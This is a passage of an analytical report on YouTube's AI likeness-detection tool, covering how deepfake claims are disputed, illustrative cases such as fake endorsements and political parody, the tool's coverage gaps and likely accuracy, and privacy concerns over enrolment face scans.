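Uploaders dispute copyright and likeness claims for similar reasons. YouTube's *Check the status of your claims* lists mistaken identification, fair use and permission among the reasons for disputing a copyright claim. These roughly correspond to arguing, against a likeness claim, that the person is not in the video, that the video is parody or that the person consented. The rights holder reviews a copyright dispute, which YouTube says it does not mediate, but YouTube itself decides privacy complaints.

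YouTube does not enforce a disputed Content ID claim until the rights holder has reviewed it. If the claim blocked the video, YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* says the uploader may be able to skip the dispute and go straight to an appeal. PPC Land's account of likeness claims mentions no such pause or shortcut. A ten-day block may be as bad as removal for a joke about that week's news.

### A fake endorsement

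Suppose the presenter's fake is a 90-second clip of a real broadcast, with her mouth and voice changed so that she recommends a pill for diabetes. All six criteria favour removal. The original broadcast proves the alteration, and the video has no AI label. The presenter is easy to identify, and the title contains her full name. The video looks real and contains no joke, and endorsing a product is one of YouTube's examples of sensitive behaviour.

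The seller could try to save the video by blurring the presenter's face. That should fail, because YouTube also counts a voice and a full name as identifying information. Adding a label would help him only with disclosure. If YouTube blocks the video with a likeness claim, he has no honest grounds to dispute it. But he can post the video again from another channel, and she would then have to spot the new match and complain again.

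The case is harder if she once advertised the pill and the manufacturer used AI to turn that advertisement into a second one. The manufacturer may own the original film, but the claim concerns her likeness. To win by arguing that she consented, the manufacturer would need a release that covers new scenes.

### A labelled political parody

Suppose a comedian posts a properly labelled AI video in which a transport minister sings an apology to passengers on a late train. The minister has enrolled, sees the match and files a removal request. The video is synthetic and realistic, and the minister is identifiable, so YouTube has to weigh the other factors. The label and the obvious joke help the comedian, and singing on a train is not sensitive behaviour, so YouTube would probably leave the video up. When the company opened the tool to politicians, Axios reported that a request does not guarantee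 removal and that YouTube allows parody and satire. If YouTube did block the video, the comedian could dispute the claim by arguing that the video is parody, citing the song, the state of the trains and the channel's other sketches.

The outcome is much less certain if the song is replaced with a short speech in which the minister calmly urges people to vote for her opponent. The comedian's regular viewers may find it funny because they know how much the two politicians dislike each other. A stranger sees a politician endorsing a candidate, which YouTube lists as sensitive behaviour. The video still has its label, but the decision now depends on whether the reviewer, who may not follow that country's politics, gets the joke.

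Somebody else could also copy ten seconds of the speech and post them without the label or the comedian's name. That copy would be a new upload with a weaker claim to be parody, so YouTube could reasonably remove it and leave the comedian's version up.

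## The case for the tool

YouTube let people file privacy complaints before it introduced likeness detection, and the tool's supporters say that it makes this right usable. Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, told Axios in 2025 that creators could already ask for the removal of AI fakes of their face or voice, and that the new technology would "scale that protection". People cannot complain about a fake they don't know about, and they will struggle to find every fake by hand if there are hundreds.

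### Finding two hundred fakes

John Mearsheimer, an American scholar of international relations, spent months pressing YouTube to remove hundreds of deepfakes of himself, according to The Star's *Whack-a-mole* (2026). The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, in *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026), counted more than 200 videos in Spanish alone that used his image and showed signs of AI. Only some of the channels labelled their videos as altered or synthetic. In *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem*, Mearsheimer (2026) wrote that some fakes fooled people who know him well, and that the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis had the same problem.

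If it takes 15 minutes to find and check one fake by hand, 200 of them take 50 hours, and the work starts again when somebody opens a new channel. Likeness detection automates the search. Because it compares faces, it can find a fake with a Spanish title, or one that never mentions the person's name, as easily as any other.

However, the tool would have solved only part of Mearsheimer's problem. eNCA (2026) carried his office's account, which was mostly about filing complaints. The office said it could not report a whole channel unless his name or image appeared in the channel's title, description or avatar, so it filed a request for every video and had to dedicate one employee to the job. The tool lets an enrolled person start a request directly from a match, but they still have to deal with each video.

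Mary Ellen Coe, YouTube's chief business officer, argues that the tool also helps people act early. In the interview that Chakraborty quoted, she called it "a foundational layer of responsibility" and said YouTube wanted public figures to "get ahead of this before something negative happens". Because YouTube searches new videos, a person could catch a fake when it has, say, 200 views. They would have to check their list soon after the upload, which is easier for an actor with an assistant than for most people.

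### Who decides which fakes are harmful

Supporters also stress that YouTube searches only for people who have agreed to it. People who enroll can opt out at any time, and TheWrap reported that YouTube then deletes the data they provided during setup.

The person in a video often knows whether they gave permission, which no software can work out. An AI-made advertisement with an actor's face looks the same whether or not the actor signed a contract for it. When YouTube backed the NO FAKES Act, a US bill on AI copies of people's faces and voices, it argued that platforms need notice from the person depicted to tell authorised content from harmful fakes.

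People also disagree about what harms them. One comedian may enjoy a fan's AI sketch that sends viewers to her channel, while another may hate being in it. Hanif told Axios in March 2026 that creators request few removals because most of what they find is "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". He also said that many creators had mainly become aware of what others were making with their faces (Sato, 2026, *YouTube is expanding its AI deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*). If YouTube automatically blocked every realistic AI face, it would remove the sketches that people like along with the ones they hate.

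This is a good argument for leaving the choice to the person when a fake could hurt only them, but it works less well for politics. Leslie Miller, YouTube's vice president of government affairs and public policy, told reporters that the March expansion to politicians and journalists was about "the integrity of the public conversation". But if a supporter posts a realistic fake of a candidate carrying a child out of a flood, the candidate has little reason to complain, even though it misleads voters. The tool protects the public conversation only when a politician's interests match the public's, as they do when the fake is unflattering.

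### A star's protection for everyone

YouTube charges nothing for the tool. The Star's *YouTube offers deepfake detection to Hollywood* quotes Jason Newman of Untitled Entertainment, a management and production firm, praising the company for this. He said a performer's face and body were their "real estate".

Free automated search matters less to Newman's clients, who could pay staff to look for fakes, than to someone like a schoolteacher, who has no manager and could not. It gives them both the same means of finding a video, which is the strongest argument for the May opening. TweakTown's *YouTube is making its AI Deepfake detection tool available to all creators* described the opening as a release to all of YouTube's adult users.

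YouTube came to this position late. In March, Hanif told reporters that including everyone in the world was "probably not" in the company's plans, Sato reported. YouTube announced the May opening two months later. Stars still have advantages, such as a manager to go through the list and an agency that can call someone at YouTube.

Alon Yamin, chief executive of the AI-detection company Copyleaks, told AFP that YouTube's decision to open the tool to public figures was a turning point. He expected detection to significantly reduce the reach of deepfakes, though not eliminate them, if it was accurate and removals were quick. Yamin sells detection software, so he has a commercial reason to think platforms need it. His conditions are still sensible, since finding a fake quickly does little good if it stays up for weeks.

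### The pressure in early 2026

In February 2026, the Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting on a rooftop. Neither actor took part. Robinson made the clip with Seedance 2.0, a new video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. He said he had used only a "two line prompt", according to Deseret News (2026). He also made clips of Pitt fighting a sword-wielding "zombie ninja" and of the two actors fighting a robot together.

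The rooftop clip passed 1.2 million views on X, according to TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video*. On February 12 the Motion Picture Association (2026), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works on a massive scale and told it to stop. Five studios, including Netflix and Disney, each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards.

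The association was not satisfied, and on February 20 it sent its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). It gave ByteDance a week to confirm in writing what the company had done.

These letters are weaker evidence of demand for YouTube's tool than they may seem. The studios complained about copyright in their films and characters, and they do not own Pitt's or Cruise's face. The clip also spread on X, which YouTube's tool does not search. The clip did not prompt YouTube to build the tool, because the company had been working with the talent agency CAA since 2024. But Robinson showed that one person could put two famous actors in a convincing scene with almost no effort. If Pitt had enrolled, the tool could have found copies of the clip on YouTube.

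AFP linked the April opening to another concern, AI videos of dead celebrities such as Michael Jackson and Elvis Presley. People had made many of these with Sora, an app that OpenAI said in March it would close. Likeness detection can do little about these videos, because the person depicted must record a selfie video to enroll. Their relatives would have to find the fakes themselves and file an ordinary complaint.

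Record companies had a more direct financial complaint. In March, Sony Music asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 songs that it said fraudsters had made with AI to impersonate its artists. Dennis Kooker, a Sony Music executive, said such fakes cause "direct commercial harm" and can damage the release of a real record, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube extends deepfake detection tool access to celebrities and talent agencies*. YouTube's original tool searched only for faces and could not find songs with cloned voices, so the company did not begin to address this complaint until it released its singing-voice tool in December.

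That release came with praise from the music business. In Diab's announcement, the reggaeton star Daddy Yankee said the tool would let artists keep control of what is theirs. Michael Nash, Universal Music Group's chief digital officer, welcomed the help with deceptive imitations, but he first addressed YouTube's decision to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. YouTube chose which endorsements to print, and artists had barely had time to use the tool, so the comments are better evidence of what the industry wanted than of how well the tool works.

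The agencies have their own business reasons to support YouTube. CAA runs the CAAvault, a service that scans and stores digital copies of its clients' faces, bodies and voices. CAA's co-chairman, Bryan Lourd, called YouTube's detection tool "talent-friendly" in YouTube's *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency*. Actors will find it harder to license authorised digital copies of themselves if anyone can make a free one and leave it online. Both the actor and the agency gain when unauthorised copies come down, so CAA's interest does not count against its opinion, but it may explain some of the enthusiasm.

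### A public broadcaster signs up

On April 23, 2026, two days after YouTube opened the tool to entertainers, the French public broadcaster France Télévisions announced that it would adopt it to protect its journalists and presenters from AI impersonation. PPC Land's *France Televisions bets on YouTube after the BBC blazed the trail* (2026) reported that YouTube has 43 million monthly users in France and that more than half of its French users get news there. A fake video of a France Télévisions presenter could therefore reach many of the people who watch her real bulletins on the same site.

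The tool was one part of a larger commercial agreement. France Télévisions will put thousands of hours of programmes on YouTube each year, and its own sales company will sell advertising around them. IBC quoted Justine Ryst, managing director of YouTube France, as saying the deal put YouTube's technology "at the service of news". The deal shows that a large newsroom thought the protection worth having, but the broadcaster signed before its staff could have used the tool much, so the deal is not evidence that the tool works. PPC Land considered it an open question whether the tool makes removals faster.

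### Content ID and the promise of income

YouTube's executives often compare likeness detection with Content ID, partly because the two systems search in a similar way and partly because Content ID lets record companies earn money from unauthorised uploads. The companies once saw those uploads only as a threat, but Diab wrote that Content ID had given the music industry "a new way to get paid". By this reasoning, an actor could one day earn money from a harmless AI clip instead of removing it or putting up with it.

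YouTube has hinted since 2024 that people might earn money from deepfakes, when it wrote that its likeness technology would protect people and "unlock new opportunities in the future". In 2025, Hanif said the company was trying out ways for creators to earn money from AI, but his example was a setting that let creators express interest in giving outside companies access to their videos, which is different from earning money on a deepfake.

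The hints became more specific in March 2026. YouTube told Axios it was considering letting people earn money from their likeness in the videos it detects, and Hanif told reporters the company was investing in the idea. Rene Ritchie, who speaks for YouTube to its creators, said in a video that safety was the "absolute priority" for now but that YouTube was exploring "entirely new revenue opportunities" (The A.V. Club, *YouTube now allows politicians, journalists to request removal of AI deepfakes*). In April, YouTube said it was still exploring the idea.

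It has not launched anything like this, either with the likeness claims it announced in August or with the singing tool it began to release in December.

Copying Content ID would not be simple. A recording has an owner who can license it, but Robinson's clip shows both Pitt and Cruise, and if Pitt wanted the income and Cruise wanted the clip removed, YouTube would have to favour one of them. The tool also lists real interviews alongside fakes, so unless YouTube could reliably tell them apart, a politician might be able to claim the income from a journalist's report about her. YouTube could limit payments to videos that their uploaders have labelled as AI-made, but that would exclude the income from unlabelled fakes.

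### Google's interest in AI video

YouTube's owner, Google, offers to find deepfakes but also helps people make AI video. It develops a video generator called Veo, which YouTube has built into Shorts, and a music generator called Lyria. Creators can also use Google's tools to make AI avatars of themselves. Whitwam (2025) argued in *YouTube’s likeness detection has arrived to help stop AI doppelgängers* that Google had helped create the problem it was now offering to manage. Tubefilter similarly wrote in April 2026 that YouTube keeps releasing products that make deepfakes easier to produce, and that much of the AI content copying actors and filmmakers is on YouTube.

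YouTube argues that AI is a legitimate creative tool and that the problem is its use without permission. Diab told Flynn that the company's philosophy is "not to de-platform or remove content entirely" but to set limits while new kinds of work develop. He said that musicians who use Lyria should still be able to earn money and appear in recommendations. The same reasoning distinguishes an AI avatar that a creator makes of herself from a copy that a stranger makes without her consent.

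The distinction is fair but doesn't fully answer the criticism. Better and cheaper generators help strangers as well as consenting creators, and Google profits from their spread. But Robinson used a ByteDance product, and even if Google withdrew every generator it sells, people would still upload convincing fakes to YouTube. The people depicted would still need a way to find those videos.

YouTube also has commercial reasons to please the people it is protecting. It calls the music industry one of its biggest partners, and it has bought the worldwide rights to show the Oscars from 2029 to 2033. Tubefilter described the April opening as an olive branch to Hollywood, where fear of AI had been a major theme of the actors' and writers' strikes. Such motives can produce a useful tool, and they may also help explain why actors without a YouTube channel got access before schoolteachers with one.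 YouTube's stated reason, that famous people face a higher risk, would also explain that order.

The conflict of interest would grow if YouTube let people earn money from their likeness. PPC Land, citing the European Broadcasting Union, reported that YouTube keeps about 45% of advertising income under its standard agreements. At that rate, YouTube would keep $450 of every $1,000 that a deepfake earned, whether the rest went to the uploader or to the person depicted. If that person had the video removed, YouTube would earn nothing more from it.

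## The objection that it misses too much and leaves the work to victims

YouTube automated the search for deepfakes but left most of the remaining work to the people shown in them. A woman whose face a scammer has copied must submit an identity document, check a list of matches and file a removal request for each fake. The scammer needs only a few minutes and a new account to post one. The fake stays up while she finds it and YouTube considers her request. By the time it comes down, thousands of people may have watched it, and some may have copied it to sites that YouTube does not search.

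That is what happens when the tool works, but if it misses the fake, she may never hear of it, and having enrolled may even make her less watchful. YouTube tells users in its Help Center that an empty list "simply indicates that we haven't detected unauthorized use" of their face, so she cannot tell whether nobody has made a fake or the software has missed one. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026) concluded that the tool looked "more useful as an alert system than a complete answer".

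### Who and what the search leaves out

The table lists the main gaps as of early December 2026.

| Gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Videos uploaded before the person enrolled | YouTube searches each video once, when it is new |
| People who have not enrolled | YouTube does not look for them and discards the data for their faces |
| Under-18s | They cannot enrol |
| People in excluded countries | They cannot enrol, and YouTube's help article does not name the countries |
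| Advertisements | The help article does not mention them, but the search may cover those that begin as new uploads |
| A speaking voice without a matching face | YouTube planned to extend the tool to audio in 2026, but has not said that it can find a voice on its own |
| A singing voice | YouTube has just begun to release a search for artists who take part |

*YouTube AI Policy 2026*, a guide from AIR Media-Tech, which sells services to creators, points out that a channel with three presenters needs three enrolments. If only the lead presenter signs up, the tool will not look for fakes of the other two.

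The age limit matters because young people are often the targets of deepfakes. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that most of the observed harm has come from fake sexual images of classmates and acquaintances, and from scams using cloned voices, rather than from videos of public figures. In a South Korean case in August 2024, deepfakes affected more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. The material spread mainly through encrypted messaging services. YouTube's tool would have done little for those victims even if it had admitted teenagers, because it does not search private chats.

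No tool that covers a single video site could fix that, so it would be unfair to blame YouTube's engineers, but it is still a reason not to describe the May opening as protection for everyone. Fakes of public figures also remain a problem on open websites. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites investment scams that used the face of the governor of the Bank of Italy, and cryptocurrency schemes that used fake celebrity endorsements.

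### Tom Hanks and the diabetes cure

In August 2024, the actor Tom Hanks warned his Instagram followers about AI-made advertisements that used his image without his consent. The following February, MediaPost's *Deepfake Tom Hanks Diabetes Ad Still Running On YouTube* reported that one had appeared in the middle of a video on the official YouTube channel of the American talk show *Late Night with Seth Meyers*. The scammers had taken footage of Hanks on another talk show, cloned his voice and edited his lips to make him appear to promote a cure for type 2 diabetes that supposedly worked in less than three weeks.

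MediaPost wrote that the advertisement was still active six months after Hanks first reported it. Google replied that the advertiser had added it only a few days earlier, and that Google's system had then flagged it for review. Both statements may be true, since a scammer can upload the same video again from a new account. Google suspended the advertiser's account, removed all its advertisements and closed two associated YouTube channels.

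YouTube had not yet opened the detection tool to actors in general. If Hanks enrolled today, the tool might well find an advertisement like this one. Google closed two channels, which suggests that the advertisements began as ordinary uploads, and the tool searches those. The face should be easy to match because the scammers changed little except the lips. But Hanks or his staff would still have to notice the match and file a request, and the advertisement could keep running in the meantime.

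Viewers also have more at stake than Hanks. A viewer with diabetes might stop taking their medicine, and needs the advertisement gone whether or not an actor's assistant checks a list that week. For this kind of fraud, action against the advertiser is better than a removal request because it takes down everything the account is running. Google still acted too late for the people who had already seen the advertisement.

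### A fake Eminem song

In early September 2026, somebody uploaded an AI-made song called "I'm Back" that imitated the rapper Eminem. Tangermann reported in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* (2026) that it had gained well over 100,000 views since the previous week. The fake appeared above several of Eminem's real songs in YouTube searches for "Eminem", including his own "I'm Back" from 26 years earlier. Tangermann thought the low-quality beat and artificial-sounding vocals showed it was fake, but commenters congratulated Eminem on his return. The video had no AI label, although its description called it a fan-made project.

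At an even pace, 100,000 views in a week is about 14,000 a day. If Eminem's staff had taken two days to find the song and YouTube another three to remove it, the song would have gained about 70,000 views by then.

The detection tool could not search for Eminem's voice in September, and a face search would have helped only if the video also showed his face recognisably. In December, YouTube began to release a singing-voice tool designed for songs like this one. Diab wrote that the tool scans YouTube automatically but did not make clear whether it covers videos already on the site. If it searches only new uploads, as the face tool does, Eminem could enrol now and still not see "I'm Back" on his list.

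YouTube can limit a fake's audience without waiting for the artist to act. Flynn reported that YouTube has been recommending low-quality AI music less often, and that YouTube Music labels songs when AI played a significant part in making them. Neither measure kept "I'm Back" from the top of the search results in its first week.

### Why creators report so few videos

Axios reported in March 2026 that YouTube's Amjad Hanif thinks creators flag few videos for removal because most matches are harmless or even good for business. In April, eWeek reported that YouTube had described the number of removals as "very small", but neither report gave a figure.

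Hanif may be right, but YouTube would also receive few requests if the tool missed most of the harmful fakes, or if people saw the fakes and did nothing. The invented figures below show how the number of requests could be the same under all three explanations.

| Explanation | Harmful fakes uploaded | Share the tool lists | Share of listed fakes that people report | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
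| Few fakes are harmful | 25 | 80% | 80% | 16 |
| The tool misses most harmful fakes | 250 | 8% | 80% | 16 |
| People rarely act | 250 | 80% | 8% | 16 |

Even if YouTube granted every request, 9 harmful fakes would stay online if Hanif is right, and 234 would if either of the other explanations is right.

YouTube could find out which explanation is correct. To check whether most matches are harmless, it could take a random sample and ask the people shown, or have independent reviewers watch the videos. To measure what the tool misses, it would need fakes of enrolled people found without it. YouTube probably has some already, because it asks enrolled people to report missed fakes through the ordinary complaint form.

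YouTube's own records should show whether creators are choosing to archive matches after watching them or have probably given up on the list, as when 500 matches sit unopened. YouTube would also need to publish how many removal requests it rejects, since removals can be rare even when requests are common.

Hanif's explanation is useful evidence about the matches that creators looked at, but it cannot cover fakes that never reached their lists. Those creators also make a living on YouTube, where a fan's AI sketch can bring them viewers, whereas a schoolteacher gains nothing from a pupil's fake. Some of the harmless matches may not have been fakes, because the tool also lists genuine clips.

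### Tests of face matching on fakes

Researchers have tested other face recognition software on faked faces, which gives some idea of how many fakes a tool like YouTube's might miss.

Several of these tests use face swaps, which put one person's face onto footage of somebody else. Face recognition software then searches a collection of real faces for the person the swap is meant to show, and the researchers count how often it ranks that person first. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) compared 14 face-swapping methods. The software picked the right person about 95% to 97% of the time with the best method, but less than 16% of the time with the two worst.

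*DiffSwap++* (2025) reported a similar test of seven methods, with scores from 61.8% to 98.2%. The lowest score was for DiffSwap, which was also one of the two worst methods in the larger comparison, where it scored under 16%. The results therefore depend heavily on the test material and the recognition software.

The low scores are less worrying than they look, because if a swap is too poor for software to recognise the person, many viewers will not recognise them either. The main exceptions are small or blurred faces, where viewers may identify the speaker from the title or voice.

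Other fakes are generated entirely by AI, with no footage of another person underneath. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) used ArcFace, a common face recognition program, to compare such clips with real footage of the same people. Clips from the generator Wan 2.2 had an average similarity of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match, and extra training to preserve faces raised this to 0.69. *One Image Is Enough* (2026) found averages between 0.63 and 0.79 with three recognition programs, but it used only 33 pairs from three TikTok sequences and left out frames in which the software found no face.

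These scores are high by ordinary standards. *HYDRO* (2026), a paper on making faces anonymous, lists the similarity that ArcFace needs for a match at different error rates. The average generated clip easily passes the thresholds for one false match in 1,000 comparisons (0.24 when converted to the same scale), one in 10,000 (0.31) and one in 100,000 (0.38).

YouTube makes so many comparisons that it needs a much lower error rate, and therefore a higher threshold. In the *HYDRO* figures, the threshold rises by 0.07 each time the error rate falls tenfold. If that continued, an error rate of one in 100 million would require a similarity of about 0.59, and the average clip from the unmodified Wan generator would fall just short. This estimate is rough, because versions of ArcFace differ and the pattern may not hold at such low rates. YouTube can also combine evidence from many frames. Still,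 the estimate suggests that a search on YouTube's scale could find most close imitations but miss many of the looser ones.

### Tests of software that detects AI

To keep genuine clips off people's lists, YouTube would need software that can tell AI-made video from real footage, but such software has done badly in independent tests.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real videos of people speaking in public and made 2,420 AI versions with seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. All the clips were silent and five seconds long. The researchers scored nine detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. The nine detectors scored between 44% and 70%, compared with 76% to 94% on an older type of fake. Human viewers correctly identified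 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos.

The detectors were trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019, so the test was hard, but the results show how a weak detector would affect a review list. Shykula and colleagues set the best detector to misjudge real videos and fakes at the same rate, and it got 36% of each wrong. Suppose YouTube used it on the news presenter with 50 genuine clips and one fake. It would cut the genuine clips on her list to about 18, saving her a lot of time, but there would be a 36% chance that it also hid the fake. With a detector this weak, YouTube could not cut the work much without missing more fakes.

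Detectors also struggle with fakes posted on social media. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 173 real and fake political videos from X, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The best detector from a university or government body had an AUROC of about 74%. Paid products generally did better but still struggled. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises other tests, in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on a different collection of fakes from social media.

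Some of the poor results may come from how researchers set up the software. On still images from the same collection, three free detectors had scored between 61% and 69%, and the best commercial one had scored 82%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) got 81% from a simple free method by tuning it better.

Recent training material matters even more. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) built a detector with an AUROC above 99.8% on current fakes. The share it caught fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later.

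Norman and Farid (2025) report a similar problem with video compression in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*. Their detector measures how much a face seems to change from frame to frame, because a swapped face tends to vary too much or too little. On webcam recordings of 219 people, it reached 96.6% accuracy on a familiar kind of face swap. When they cut the amount of data in the videos by a quarter, accuracy fell to 71.6%. Retraining the detector on compressed videos raised it to 94.9%.

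YouTube can keep a detector up to date more easily than a university can, because it receives new fakes every day and knows exactly how it compresses them. However, an update will not help with videos YouTube has already searched.

### Testing YouTube's own tool

None of these researchers tested YouTube's tool, and no independent test of it appears to exist. eWeek pointed out in April that YouTube had not yet shared enough about the tool's accuracy and false positives for outsiders to judge it.

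Investigators such as Maldita.es, which counted deepfakes of John Mearsheimer on YouTube, have shown that large numbers of fakes get past the platform's general defences. Outsiders cannot see anyone's review list, so they cannot tell from these counts what share of the fakes the tool would catch.

Researchers could get around this with volunteers. Fifty enrolled adults could each agree to 20 harmless fakes of themselves, which the researchers would label as AI-made and upload from other accounts. The volunteers would then report which of the 1,000 videos appeared in their lists. The researchers could use different generators and make some faces small or blurred to find out which fakes the tool misses. They could also include volunteers who had never posted a video, to see whether the tool works less well for people who supplied only a selfie.

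The test would be inexpensive, and YouTube could run a larger one itself. Until someone runs one, the best available estimate comes from research on other software, which suggests that the tool should recognise most clear fakes of an enrolled person's face if YouTube does not filter the matches too strictly. Missed faces alone are therefore unlikely to explain why creators file so few requests. This estimate does not cover voice-only fakes, which the tool did not scan for in the period YouTube described.

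### How YouTube answers

YouTube calls the feature experimental, says it is "still tuning the software" and asks people to report fakes that the tool has missed. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about individual mistakes, but a less convincing reason for publishing no error rates, since the first large group of creators got access more than a year ago. People need those figures most while a tool is experimental, because they have to decide how much to rely on it.

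YouTube's better answer is that people can still use the ordinary complaint form to report an old video, a cloned voice or a fake that the tool missed. Most of the gaps in the table therefore limit the search but not the right to complain. But the tool's supporters say this right is of little use without a search, and if they are right, the gaps are serious.

The company can also remove harmful videos under its rules on spam and deceptive practices, which it used to close the channels behind the Hanks advertisement. Google told MediaPost that a recent policy change allowed "stronger and faster account-level action" against fake endorsements. These rules do not depend on the person in the video to act, so they suit medical and investment scams better than likeness detection does. They are less useful to people targeted by humiliating fakes that don't sell anything.

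YouTube could reduce the work without taking the decision away from the person depicted. It could search older videos when someone enrols, as Content ID does when a rights holder adds a new work. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of each fake it removes and block identical copies, so Hanks would not have to complain about the same video every time a scammer opened a new account. The help article on likeness detection mentions neither step.

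## The objection to handing over a face scan

To use YouTube's deepfake detection tool, people have to give the company a video of their face and a government identity document. Google, which owns YouTube, also builds AI video generators and needs large amounts of footage to train them. Critics therefore say the tool makes people entrust their face to the kind of company they have most reason to worry about. Users could not replace their faces if Google loosened its policies or thieves broke into its database.

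Zukas (2026), in *YouTube Is Asking Users to Enroll in a Biometric Database*, contrasted a leaked face template with a leaked password, which its owner can change. The Illinois General Assembly (2008) gave a similar reason for the state's biometric privacy law, noting that people can change a compromised social security number but cannot change their biometrics. Some creators were also uneasy about providing an identity document. "I was 100% on board, up until the ID upload," wrote one commenter quoted in Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026).

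### What a thief could do with the data

People can't change their faces the way they can change a password, but a stolen face template is less useful than a stolen password. The template is a list of numbers from one particular neural network, so a bank or phone that uses a different network couldn't compare it with its own templates. YouTube could also retrain its network and replace every template, much as a company resets passwords after a leak.

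The selfie video is a greater risk than the face template. Some banks check new customers remotely with an identity document and a short video of their face, so a stolen selfie video with a legal name attached could help an impostor pass. Zukas, who writes for a company that sells VPN software, predicts that a leak would give hackers access to victims' most sensitive accounts, though a template alone would not do that. He also describes a database of hundreds of millions of users, but enrolment is optional and he gives no figure for how many people have signed up.

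The risk depends on how public a person already is. A news presenter has years of footage online under her own name, so her selfie reveals little new. A schoolteacher who has never posted a video may be giving Google its first good recording of her face, linked to her legal name. She is also less likely to be the target of a deepfake, so the tool probably helps her less.

### What YouTube keeps and when it deletes it

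In its help article, YouTube sets out the following terms.

| Data | Where it is | How long YouTube keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie video, full legal name and likeness template | An internal YouTube database, under a unique identifier | Up to three years after the person last signed in to YouTube, or until they turn off the tool or delete their account |
| Information from the identity document | The person's Google payments profile | The person can delete it at any time |
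| Face data of people who have not enrolled | Nowhere, according to YouTube | YouTube says it discards the data immediately after the scan |

The three-year limit protects people less than it seems, because the period restarts whenever they sign in to YouTube. Someone who enrols in 2026, forgets about the tool and watches videos every week while signed in could still have a template in the database in 2036. YouTube has a stricter rule for the recordings behind creators' AI avatars. In *Your data and using AI features on YouTube*, it promises to delete them if the person doesn't use or access them for three years, even if that person still visits the site.

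Someone who wants to leave completely has to turn off the tool, which deletes the selfie video, name and template, and also delete the information from the identity document in their payments profile. YouTube may take up to 24 hours to stop looking for matches, and it gives no deadline for deleting the data.

Users may also not expect colleagues to see their legal names. If several people have enrolled through one channel, YouTube shows each person's full legal name beside the videos that contain their face, where everyone with access to the list can see it. A performer who uses a stage name might not want a freelance editor to know the real one.

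### The optional consent

During enrolment, YouTube also asks for permission to use a person's face and voice templates to improve its detection models, which recognise people and do not generate video. People can refuse and still use the tool. Agreeing could help others, since training on a wider range of faces may reduce the gaps in error rates between groups.

It is unclear whether the box for this consent starts out ticked. To withdraw, users have to "uncheck the optional checkbox", but that would be true whether the box was ticked by default or by the user. *How to protect yourself from YouTube deepfakes* (Okumoko, 2026) advises people to opt out before they finish enrolling, which suggests the box is already ticked. Zukas wrote that "the default at enrollment is to ask you to agree", but that may mean only that users are asked the question when they enroll.

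The default setting matters under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires people to consent through an active choice, so a box that a company has ticked in advance does not count. It also matters in practice because many people click through forms without changing anything.

Okumoko also says that YouTube deletes a person's data once they opt out. According to the help article, that happens when they turn off the whole tool. Unticking the box only withdraws permission to use the templates for improvement, and YouTube keeps the face template because it still needs it to search for the person. YouTube does not explain what happens to a detection model it has already trained using their template.

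### The dispute of December 2025

The argument over generative AI became public in December 2025, when CNBC published *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators*. Experts told CNBC that YouTube had tied the tool to Google's general privacy policy, which allows Google to use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features". They feared that Google could one day train its models on the data users submit to enrol.

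YouTube replied that Google had never used creators' biometric data to train AI models. Its spokesman, Jack Malon, said the company used enrolment data only to verify people's identity and run the tool. YouTube was "considering ways to make the in-product language clearer" but would not change the underlying policy. It did not say what the new wording would be or when it would appear.

The passage CNBC quoted does not clearly support the critics' reading, because a selfie video sent to YouTube for an identity check is not public content in the ordinary sense. The passage does cover the videos that creators publish, and CNBC had reported in July that Google trained its Veo 3 generator on some of the more than 20 billion videos on YouTube. Refusing to enrol therefore doesn't keep a creator's face out of Google's training data. If the critics are right, enrolling is a greater risk for the schoolteacher,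 who has no uploads that Google could already train on.

The experts CNBC named run companies that compete with YouTube's tool. Dan Neely is chief executive of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, and both companies look for unauthorised uses of their clients' likenesses. Both men said they would not currently recommend the tool to any client. Neely warned that people who give up control of their likeness "may never get it back". Vermillio said in *YouTube Exploiting Your Likeness is not a “False Alarm”* that its complaint wasn't about selling services, but the same page promotes its TraceID product. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI training* (2025) reports that Loti had raised $16.2 million that April after opening its own service to the public.

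Their commercial interest is a reason to discount their advice to avoid a free rival, especially since a client who chose one of their services would still have to trust a private company with their likeness. It doesn't make them wrong about the policy, which anyone can read. Arrigoni also argued that linking a name to a person's facial biometrics could help someone make a more convincing synthetic copy of them. That argument is weak when applied to celebrities, since anyone can already find plenty of footage under their names.

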